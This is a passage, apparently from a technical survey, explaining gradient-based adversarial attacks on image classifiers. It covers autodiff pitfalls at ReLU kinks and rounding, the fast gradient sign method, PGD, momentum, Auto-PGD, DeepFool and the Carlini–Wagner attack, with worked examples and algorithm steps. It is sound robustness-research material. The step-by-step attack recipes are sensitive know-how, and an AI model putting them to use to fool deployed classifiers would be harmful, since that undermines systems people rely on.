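With one variable, reverse mode is the slowest of the three, because its record-keeping brings no benefit. By 50 variables, it takes about twice as long as evaluating the function, compared with nearly 29 times for numerical differentiation. The exact ratios should be treated with some caution, because the function is tiny next to a neural network and the measured ratio for numerical differentiation is far below the expected one. That method evaluated the function on both sides of each point, and two evaluations per variable would give a ratio of 100 at 50 variables. The last column is still flat, as the theory predicts.

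Reverse mode needs extra memory because the software has to keep values from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. In the worst case, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some of the values and recomputing the rest. In one case that Baydin's group cite, it cut the memory for training a recurrent network, which processes sequences, by up to 95% while adding 33% to the computing time. An attack on one image needs less memory than training, which usually stores these values for a whole batch of images at once.

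Reverse mode also requires access to the program, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that reverse mode can't be used on a function whose values come from a physical measurement or somebody else's software, because there is no record of operations to work back through.

### What the software returns at a kink

A ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but no derivative at zero. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021) report in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX all use 0 there. Any value from 0 to 1 is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a line that touches the graph at that point and never rises above it. As a general rule, PyTorch uses the subgradient of smallest norm for functions that curve upwards. For the maximum of two equal numbers, this rule gives each number a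 derivative of 0.5, as explained in the user-forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*.

The small network has a kink at x = (0.6, 0.2), where a₂ = 3 × 0.2 − 0.6 = 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, the second ReLU counts as off and the margin's gradient is (2, −1), which is correct on the side of the kink where a₂ < 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, 3 × 0.2 rounds to slightly more than 0.6, so the unit counts as on and the gradient is (3, −4), which is correct on the side where a₂ > 0.

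Automatic differentiation sometimes returns a derivative that doesn't match the function's slope on either side of a point. For example, ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) always equals t, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at t = 0 the software takes both ReLU derivatives as 0 and returns 0. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) describes a program that subtracts one implementation of the maximum function from another. Its output is always zero, yet automatic differentiation gives it a nonzero derivative at some inputs.

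In exact arithmetic, such points are too rare to matter. Bolte and colleagues show that reverse mode gives the true gradient of a ReLU network at almost every input, and that its computational overhead still doesn't depend on the number of inputs. They also prove that deciding whether a ReLU program is differentiable at a given point is NP-hard, so software can't be expected to check for kinks in general.

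Rounding makes the kinks easier to hit. Bertoin and colleagues trained two identical networks on the same data, setting the ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 in one and 1 in the other. The weights were identical until step 65, when a hidden unit received an input of exactly zero, and then they diverged. In a separate test, they drew 1,000 sets of random weights for another network and ran all of MNIST through it with each set. The choice of derivative changed at least one weight gradient for 40% of the sets in 32-bit arithmetic, all of them in 16-bit and none in 64-bit. Only a few batches of images were affected, but the changes were large. These tests concern weight gradients over an entire dataset, so the problem should arise much less often in an attack on a single image. The attack's next step can also correct a bad one.

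Automatic differentiation can also return an undefined result, which is more disruptive. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) gives the example of √(x × 0), which is always zero and so has a derivative of zero. But the slope of the square root at zero is infinite, and the software multiplies infinity by zero and returns "not a number". An attacker can trigger the same fault by coding the ℓ2 norm as the square root of a sum of squares and starting the search from a perturbation of zero.

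### Rounding, argmax and other steps

Rounding is a bigger obstacle than a kink because its derivative is correct but useless. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of 256 levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The backward pass multiplies by that zero, so the input gradient is zero for every pixel, even though the network itself is as easy to fool as before.

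The same is true of argmax, which picks the class with the highest score. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives softmax as a smooth replacement. Some defences have put non-differentiable steps in front of a network, which can prevent gradient methods from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

*Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls* (Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues, 2023) treats such cases as part of a general problem. Automatic differentiation finds the derivative of the program as written, which may differ greatly from the derivative of the function the programmer had in mind. A sine function implemented as a lookup table can be accurate for every input and still have a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Numerical differentiation can do better, because a step that spans several table entries gives an estimate of the overall slope.

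Shortcuts in code cause similar errors. If a program returns 0 when x is 0 and returns x otherwise, it computes x correctly, but automatic differentiation gives a derivative of 0 instead of 1 at x = 0. Hückelheim's group notes that some linear-algebra routines take such a shortcut when a factor is 0 or 1. Black and white pixels often have exactly these values, so a zero in the input gradient may come from a shortcut in the code. Changing the pixel and running the model again is a simple way to check.

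### From backpropagation to general tools

Reverse mode was decades old when Biggio's group wrote out their formulas. Baydin and colleagues say that Linnainmaa's 1970 work is often cited as its first published description. They credit Speelpenning with the first truly automatic version, a 1980 system that took a program in a general-purpose language and produced the code for its derivatives. Gasnikov and colleagues, in a survey written to mark a prize for Nesterov, give more weight to a 1984 result by Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky on how much computation a gradient takes.

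Machine-learning researchers reinvented the method several times under the name backpropagation, and Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous in 1986. Backpropagation is reverse mode applied to a network's error. The formula that Biggio's group derived for their neural network is the same chain rule written out for one hidden layer. Szegedy's group could already search deep networks with L-BFGS in 2013, before most of today's libraries existed.

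Baydin and Pearlmutter (2014) wrote in *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* that practitioners "make scant use of available tools". Baydin and Pearlmutter meant that researchers still spent considerable effort deriving gradients by hand for each new model, while other fields had long used general tools. They concede, however, that research compilers that produced very efficient derivative code were not yet available in production-quality systems.

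Theano and later TensorFlow brought automatic gradients into everyday machine learning. In both, the user described the model as a graph of operations in a mini-language, and the framework then optimised and ran the graph. Van Merriënboer, Breuleux and colleagues note in *Automatic differentiation in ML* (2018) that this design made it easy to spread the work over many machines but did not allow recursion, in which a function calls itself. Theano was something of a hybrid, since it used a heavily optimised form of symbolic differentiation.

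A second group of libraries, including autograd, Chainer and PyTorch, let users write the model as an ordinary Python program. The library records the operations on a "tape" as they run, then goes through the tape in reverse. Recording delays every operation, which van Merriënboer and colleagues found to be a drawback for models built from single numbers or short vectors. Image networks consist mostly of large matrix operations, so the delay affects them less. Because the library makes a new record on each run, loops and branches need no special treatment. PyTorch's documentation describes this as "what you run is what you differentiate". In 2022, Bolte and colleagues named TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX as the standard libraries and described gradients that take little computation as the root of a revolution in machine-learning software.

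Automatic differentiation lets attackers change the loss or the model without deriving a new gradient by hand. To replace cross-entropy with the logit difference, they edit one line and the library computes the new gradient. They can also include a resizing or colour-correction step in the program and differentiate through it together with the network. The same function call would now compute the gradients for the linear classifier, the support vector machine and the neural network of 2013.

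## Searching within a fixed budget

The fastest attack in common use computes the input gradient once and takes a single step, as large as the budget allows. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method. They wanted to train networks on adversarial examples, which meant computing new ones throughout training, and the L-BFGS search of 2013 was too slow for that.

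### One step to the edge of the budget

For a small perturbation δ, the loss is close to a linear function:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here g is the input gradient and d is the number of input values. L(x) is fixed, so the attacker only has to maximise the sum. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δ_i take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is ε where the derivative is positive and −ε where it is negative:

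δ = ε sign(g)

The size of each derivative affects how much the loss rises but not which way the pixel should move.

Under the other norms, changing one pixel more leaves less of the budget for the others. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation points along the gradient and has length ε, so pixels with larger derivatives change more. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker uses the whole budget on the pixel with the largest derivative, since a unit of change has the most effect there. If that pixel reaches black or white, the rest of the budget goes to the pixel with the next largest derivative.

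The example network from the previous section gave the input (0.6, 0.4) a margin of 0.2, and the margin's gradient there was (3, −4). The loss rises in the opposite direction. With ε = 0.05, the three steps are:

| Norm | Perturbation | New input | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.05, 0.05) | (0.55, 0.45) | −0.15 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.03, 0.04) | (0.57, 0.44) | −0.05 |
| ℓ1 | (0, 0.05) | (0.6, 0.45) | 0 |

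The sign step makes the network misclassify the input. The linear prediction of the margin is exact because neither ReLU switches on or off during the step. The loss curves slightly, so it rises to 0.771 rather than the predicted 0.756.

The ℓ∞ step does the most damage in the table partly because the same ε allows more change under that norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by ε moves the image √3072, or about 55, times as far as an ℓ2 step of length ε. This difference affects a comparison in AI Village's introductory tutorial, *Gradient Attacks*. The tutorial first adds the raw gradient, multiplied by ε, to CIFAR-10 images, and the attack mostly fails because the gradients have lengths of only 0.000002 to 0.003. Scaling each gradient to length 1 works much better, and the sign step works best, but the tutorial uses the same values of ε throughout, so the comparison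 between these two favours the sign step.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow's group chose a linear step because they thought linearity caused adversarial examples. Suppose a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have an average absolute size of m. Changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. If ε = 0.01, which is 1% of a pixel's range, and m = 0.1, the score rises by about 0.8 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and about 150 for a colour photograph with 150,528 values.

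The score of the unaltered image can also grow with n. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, positive and negative terms largely cancel, and the score typically grows only in proportion to √n. The sign perturbation shifts every term in the same direction, so its effect relative to that score grows like √n. Fawzi and colleagues found the same factor between random and searched perturbations.

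Although neural networks are not linear, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable to adversarial examples. An earlier guess had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose units such as ReLUs because near-linear behaviour makes networks easier to train, and they tune networks of S-shaped units to operate mostly in the range where the curve is almost straight. If networks are that close to linear, a perturbation designed for a linear model should work against them too.

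They tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.25. The error rate was 99.9% for a softmax classifier without hidden layers and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. The maxout network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1. For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with two classes, no perturbation within the budget can do more damage than the sign step. When the task was telling 3s from 7s, the sign step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

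A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these perturbations are easy to see. Goodfellow's group justify it by arguing that nearly every MNIST pixel represents either "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits. They also show a photograph that GoogLeNet, a large image network, misclassifies when each value changes by only 0.007.

The results support the linear explanation less firmly than the group suggests. A single step succeeds whenever it ends with the margin below zero, which can happen on a strongly curved surface as well as a flat one.

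### Theorems about random networks

Later theorems show that near-linearity really does produce adversarial examples in networks with random weights. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network whose single output gives one class when positive and the other when negative. For an input x of length √d, they proved that three things hold with high probability:

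- The output is of ordinary size, roughly 1, because the contributions of the hidden units mostly cancel.
- The gradient also has a length of roughly 1.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d.

A step of roughly constant length along the gradient is therefore enough to change the output's sign. The perturbation's size relative to the input is about 1/√d, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network. The attack can stay close to the image, so it works even though the function may be very complicated farther away.

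Their proof for ReLUs requires more hidden units than inputs, though not exponentially more. Other researchers have since removed many such conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to networks with any fixed number of layers. But it also showed that if the number of layers grows fast enough with the number of inputs, a random network computes almost the same output everywhere, so it has no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width. Its proof requires the function to be nearly linear only along the gradient, rather than in every direction around the image.

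Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples but gave no method for finding them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, then proved that one gradient step finds them with at least 95% probability, at a distance of order 1/√d relative to the input. Their proof covers smoothed versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

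Montanari and Wu point out that these theorems explain why a gradient finds adversarial examples so easily, which purely geometric arguments do not. Those arguments show that in high dimensions, nearly every point can lie close to a decision boundary because of how volume is distributed, which would explain only why adversarial examples are common.

However, a network with random weights has not been trained, so its answers are meaningless. Training increases the margins, so a trained network's output may no longer be small compared with the change that a short step can cause. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close to linear.

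The theorems about trained networks cover narrower cases. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) shows that training can produce a vulnerable two-layer ReLU network even when a robust one would classify the training data equally well. According to Montanari and Wu, the result applies when the number of training examples is at most √d, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, that limit is 55 images, while the training set has 50,000. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) finds the same kind of vulnerability in two-layer networks that do well on new data.

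In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) prove that a two-layer network trained on data in a flat, lower-dimensional part of the input space stays almost linear in directions perpendicular to the data. In experiments, a linear approximation also gave good predictions of trained models' outputs after both random and adversarial steps. But they accept that ordinary classifiers can't be entirely linear at this scale, because multi-step attacks succeed more often than single-step ones.

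### When one step fails

A one-dimensional example shows how a single step can miss an adversarial example. Suppose an attacker can change one number, δ, by up to 1 in either direction, and the margin is 4(δ − 0.5)² − 0.2. At δ = 0 the margin is 0.8 and its slope is −4, so the linear approximation predicts a margin of −3.2 at δ = 1. The actual margin there is 0.8, the same as at the start, because the step jumps over the region between about 0.28 and 0.72 where the classifier errs. Two steps of 0.25, with the slope recomputed after the first, reach δ = 0.5 and a margin of −0.2.

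A single step of 0.5 would also have worked. The one-step attack can therefore fail at a larger budget and succeed at a smaller one, even though the larger budget allows every perturbation the smaller one does.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, saw a similar effect when they attacked Inception v3, a photograph classifier, on 50,000 ImageNet images. A single step halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets, which started at 2 grey levels out of 255. Accuracy then stayed roughly level as the budget grew to 32, and beyond that, larger single steps worked mainly by making the pictures unrecognisable. At budgets below 48, many small steps did better than a single large one.

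*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compared one-step and repeated-step attacks on four ImageNet networks. One step fooled Inception v3 on 72.3% of images, and repeated steps fooled it on all of them. On Inception-ResNet v2, repeated steps raised the success rate from 55.3% to 99.6%.

The weakness of single-step attacks is clearest in networks trained on single-step examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that when the perturbation budget used in training was large, such networks learned to resist a single step but had no robustness against repeated steps. They also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which a single step along that gradient could not have produced. Bubeck and colleagues say that nobody has a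 satisfactory theory of why networks can resist one step but not several.

### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin's group called their repeated version the basic iterative method. It starts from the original image. Each step changes every pixel by one grey level, according to the sign of its derivative, and then clips any value that has left the budget. They used a few more steps than are needed to reach the edge of the budget, for example 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels.

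Mądry's group added a random start and used the standard name from optimisation, projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative. For an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the attack loss at x + δ.
3. Replace δ with δ + α sign(g).
4. Project: clip each entry of δ to the range from −ε to ε, and each pixel of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
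5. Save x + δ if the model misclassifies it, or if its loss is the highest so far.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for a fixed number of rounds, then return the best saved point.

The fifth step is a precaution that adds little computation, but basic versions omit it. In the one-dimensional example, steps of 0.4 take δ from 0 to 0.4, then to 0.8, then back to 0.4, and so on. The classifier is wrong at 0.4 but not at 0.8, so without the fifth step, the attack's success would depend on when it stopped. Saving misclassified points separately also avoids the problem that Robey's group found with cross-entropy, which can be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one.

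For an ℓ2 budget, each step moves δ a distance α in the direction of the gradient. If δ becomes longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction.

The basic iterative method, PGD's predecessor, clips after every step, which is equivalent to projection for an ℓ∞ budget. Surveys sometimes misstate how the two methods differ. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), for example, attributes the difference to projection. The library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as PGD without a random start.

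The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together, because their product limits how far the attack can move each pixel. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, which it describes as consistent with common practice. Each pixel can move up to 5ε, and the permitted range is 2ε wide, so the attack can reach any point in the range from any start. In their main MNIST test, Mądry's group used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. A pixel could move at most 0.4 in a range 0.6 wide, so a run that began near one edge could not reach the other.

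Frank–Wolfe attacks, another family of methods, avoid projection. At each step, the attack uses the current gradient to find the point that a single sign step from the original image would reach, then moves part of the way towards it. The current point, this target and the straight line between them all lie within the budget, so the search never leaves it. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that the plain version reduced accuracy more than PGD did for all three types of model and both datasets tested. More elaborate versions did worse, possibly because they changed too few pixels.

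### One hundred thousand random starts

A gradient search can stop at a local maximum of the loss even when a higher one exists within the budget. Mądry's group investigated this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising.

The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as randomly chosen points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. But for any given image and network, the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This held for ordinary networks and for networks trained on PGD examples, which had much lower losses. The loss dipped along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

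Mądry and colleagues concluded that the search problem is tractable in practice, despite its many local maxima. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find significantly better maxima than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

The test gives good evidence that rerunning PGD on the same image raises the loss only a little. It is weaker evidence about maxima that PGD rarely reaches, as Mądry's group acknowledge. If none of 100,000 independent starts leads to a higher maximum, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 start in 33,000 would. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a region that small could still contain an adversarial example. The group also published these distributions for only a few images.

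Similar losses do not guarantee the same classification either. When the best perturbations bring an image close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can determine whether the model errs. The same paper gives these results for an MNIST network trained on PGD examples:

| Steps per run | Accuracy after 1 run | Accuracy after 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

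An attack with 20 runs succeeds if any one of them does. At 40 steps per run, the extra runs broke almost 3% of the test images, but the attack took 20 times as much computation as a single run. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) describes an attack that tries to get more from each run by learning which starting directions work well against a particular model and dropping images that appear hard to attack.

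### Momentum

Repeated steps can waste effort by zigzagging. If a pixel's derivative changes sign from one step to the next, PGD moves the pixel up, then down, then up again. Momentum reduces this by following a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one. Dong's group update the total G and then the image x as follows:

G ← μG + g/‖g‖₁

x ← x + α sign(G)

The factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and setting it to 0 gives the ordinary method. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives every gradient the same overall size, which keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. Suppose μ is 1 and a pixel's scaled derivatives over three steps are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, so the pixel's value increases at all three steps.

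The running total can also carry the search past a minor local maximum that would trap it if it followed only the latest gradient. Dong and colleagues found that momentum had little room to improve white-box results, because repeated steps without it already succeeded on 98.6% to 100% of images. Momentum did improve transfer to other models. Of the images they computed on Inception v3 with momentum, 48.8% also fooled Inception v4, compared with 22.8% for repeated steps without momentum and 28.2% for a single step. Repeating the step without momentum therefore made the attack stronger against the model it used but weaker against others. Dong's group compare this to overfitting, because the search settles into a maximum peculiar to one network.

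### Choosing the step size automatically

With PGD, the attacker still has to choose a step size. Large steps explore the permitted region quickly but overshoot, while small steps increase the loss reliably but may never leave a poor area. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss usually stops rising after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small, so a long run with a badly chosen step size is not a strong attack. Their method, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with large steps and reduces them when progress slows, so the attacker chooses only the number of steps.

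The first step has size 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so under an ℓ∞ budget it moves every pixel with a nonzero derivative to the edge of its range, wherever the search began. Each later step uses a form of momentum, adding 75% of the new gradient move to 25% of the previous move.

At fixed checkpoints, the method decides whether to halve the step size. For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The gaps shrink because early exploration needs time, while later fine-tuning benefits from frequent adjustment. The method halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

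- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

By the first checkpoint, for example, at least 17 of the 22 steps must have increased the loss. After each halving of the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. In the one-dimensional example, where steps of 0.4 bounced between 0.4 and 0.8, a step of 0.1 from 0.4 would reach the lowest margin immediately. If the step size is halved at each of the first seven checkpoints, the last steps of the run have size ε/64.

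The checkpoints depend on the planned length of the run, so a run of 1,000 steps differs from a run of 100 steps even during the first 100. The longer run explores for 220 steps before it can reduce the step size. Its loss rises more slowly at the beginning but ends higher than the shorter run's.

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) goes further by giving each pixel its own step size, based on its past gradients. But PGD and APGD are still regularly used. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which proposes a new type of robust network, still describes APGD as the remedy for problems that can arise with PGD.

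APGD also tests the conjecture that no gradient attack would do significantly better than PGD. Croce and Hein ran it on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry's group had trained. It reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum did at any of seven fixed step sizes, although both methods use only gradients. Fixed-step runs had therefore been stopping below the highest loss that a gradient search can reach, and the agreement between their results was not evidence that they had reached it.

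APGD improved only modestly on the best fixed-step version, though, lowering average robust accuracy under cross-entropy by a further 0.84 percentage points on the 43 models that Croce and Hein also used to compare attack losses. The conjecture is therefore a fairly good rule of thumb for an attacker who picks a good step size.

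## Searching for the smallest change that causes an error

APGD and the other fixed-budget attacks test one value of ε at a time. An attacker can search for the smallest successful perturbation by repeating such an attack in a binary search over ε, which narrows the range of possible values about a thousandfold in ten runs. Minimum-norm attacks instead change the size of the perturbation as they run, and return an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. Most of them were designed to fix a particular weakness in an earlier one.

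### L-BFGS and the penalty method

Projection makes a fixed budget easy to enforce. In the minimum-norm problem the constraint is that the model errs, and no such shortcut exists, since finding the nearest misclassified image is the whole problem. Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty method, which drops the constraint and adds a term to the objective that is large while the constraint fails. For a target class t, they solved:

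minimise c‖δ‖ + L_t(x + δ) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Here L_t is the cross-entropy for the target class, −ln p_t, and the constant c sets the weight given to the perturbation's size. The optimiser, box-constrained L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the objective from the last few gradients and keeps every pixel within its allowed range.

The result depends heavily on c. The small example network gives the input (0.6, 0.4) a margin of 0.2, and the margin's gradient there is (3, −4). The margin is linear near this input, so we can solve the penalised problem exactly for each c, with the wrong class as the target:

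| c | Length of the best δ | Margin at x + δ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2.6 | 0.024 | 0.08 |
| 2.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.121 | −0.41 |
| 1 | 0.317 | −1.39 |

At c = 3 the search stays at the original input, and at c = 1 it goes about eight times as far as necessary. The best value is just below 2.5, but the attacker can't know this in advance, so they run a line search, repeating the whole optimisation for one value of c after another. Because c multiplies the norm in Szegedy and colleagues' formulation, the largest c that works gives the shortest perturbation, although they describe looking for the smallest.

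The penalty method would find the smallest change exactly if the loss were convex, but for a neural network it only approximates it. It is also slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that it took more than 50 seconds per image for one CIFAR-10 network on a laptop.

### DeepFool: stepping to the boundary

DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli's group proposed instead, has no penalty and no constant. For a linear classifier with margin m and gradient g, the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has a formula:

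δ = −(m / ‖g‖₂²) g

On the example network, this gives −(0.2/25) × (3, −4) = (−0.024, 0.032), a step of length 0.04. The new input is (0.576, 0.432), where both logits equal 0.72, so the step lands exactly on the boundary.

When the margin is not linear, DeepFool recomputes the gradient at each new point and steps again. This is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The discussion of single-step attacks used the one-dimensional margin 4(δ − 0.5)² − 0.2, where a full-budget step jumped over the errors. On the same margin, DeepFool moves δ from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.267 and 0.2762, just short of the boundary at 0.2764.

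A point on the boundary, or just short of it, is not yet misclassified. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the final perturbation by 1.02, which brings the example network's margin to −0.004.

With more than two classes, the attack estimates the distance to each wrong class by dividing the gap between that class's logit and the correct class's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. It then steps towards the nearest class, which may not be the one with the second-highest logit. For example, a class that trails by 1 is 0.5 away if the gap's gradient has length 2, while a class that trails by 2 is 0.2 away if the gap's gradient has length 10. This comparison requires the gradient of every logit, so each step takes one backward pass per class.

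The same reasoning works for other norms. The distance to a linear boundary is the margin divided by the size of the gradient, but measured in a different norm, called the dual norm. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. For the example network:

| Norm of the perturbation | Size of the gradient in the dual norm | Smallest budget that reaches the boundary | Perturbation |
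|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.0286 | (−0.0286, 0.0286) |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.04 | (−0.024, 0.032) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 0.05 | (0, 0.05) |

All three budgets measure the distance from the same input to the same boundary, so a smaller number under one norm does not mean the network is weaker under that norm.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needs fewer than three steps, and that its perturbations are slightly smaller than those of L-BFGS and about a fifth the size of those from a single sign step. The comparison with the sign step favours DeepFool because it measures ℓ2 length, while the sign step is the best linear step for ℓ∞, and because the sign step used the same ε for every image, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Measured in ℓ∞, DeepFool's perturbations were only about two to three times smaller.

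DeepFool stops at the first error it finds, which may not be the nearest. At the nearest point on a smooth boundary, the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary, but DeepFool doesn't check for this. Matyasko and Chau (2021) add in *PDPGD* that it doesn't keep pixels within their range. Croce and Hein's later Fast Adaptive Boundary attack addresses both problems by projecting exactly onto the linearised boundary within the pixel limits and biasing its steps back towards the original image.

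### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty method and tested each of its parts. They designed their attack to defeat defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. For the ℓ2 norm and a target class t, it solves:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x + δ) = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

The constant now multiplies the loss rather than the norm, so a larger c puts more weight on causing the error. The setting κ controls how far the target's logit should exceed all the others. At κ = 0 the attack looks for the smallest perturbation, and higher values produce more confident errors.

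With κ = 0, the loss f stops falling once the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes, so moving further only adds to the norm. On the example network, a c below 0.016 gives a perturbation of length 2.5c, which is too short to reach the boundary. Once c is at least 0.016, the length is exactly 0.04. The cross-entropy loss kept falling past the boundary, so a poorly chosen constant produced perturbations several times too long.

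On a real network, a large c can still make the perturbation larger than necessary, because the first steps reduce f as fast as possible regardless of the norm and can lead to a distant part of the boundary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest over all values of c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

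The gradient of f should also stay roughly the same size throughout the search, because the same constant c is used throughout. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, while the target's probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. An objective based on that probability needed an average c of about a million to make progress at the start, which was far too large once the curve steepened. They give the same explanation for the weaker results of cross-entropy, but it fits less well because the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy is not small at the start.

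The attack also needs to keep pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, since the optimiser doesn't know that the pixel has moved. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions. A pixel that has gone far beyond 1 has a derivative of zero, so the search can't bring it back. Carlini and Wagner instead replace each pixel by a new variable w:

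x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

tanh is an S-shaped curve with values between −1 and 1, so any w gives a valid pixel and the optimiser can change w freely. A pixel of 0.6 corresponds to w ≈ 0.20. The drawback is that nearly black or white pixels respond slowly, because a small change in w changes a pixel of value x by 2x(1 − x) times as much. This factor is 0.48 for a pixel of 0.6 but only 0.02 for one of 0.99.

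Their own measurements don't show that tanh is better than projection. For random targets on MNIST with the logit difference, the average perturbation was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with projection (clipping after each step) and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

The full attack runs as follows:

1. Set w so that it reproduces the original image, and choose a starting value of c, such as 0.01.
2. Minimise the objective over w for up to 10,000 steps, and save the shortest perturbation that causes the desired error.
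3. Lower c if the run succeeded and raise it if it failed, using binary search.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically for nine rounds in total, and return the shortest perturbation saved.

The optimiser is Adam, which combines momentum with a separate step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions but took longer. The attacker can start from several random points near the image to avoid poor local optima.

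Other norms need further changes. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm involves only the largest entry of δ, so if two entries are 0.5 and 0.499, the search reduces the first while the second grows, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner replace the norm with a penalty on every entry above a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% whenever all the entries are below it. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least to the error, and repeat until the attack fails. They estimate each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by its derivative. When they instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, the attack altered 1.5 times as many pixels.

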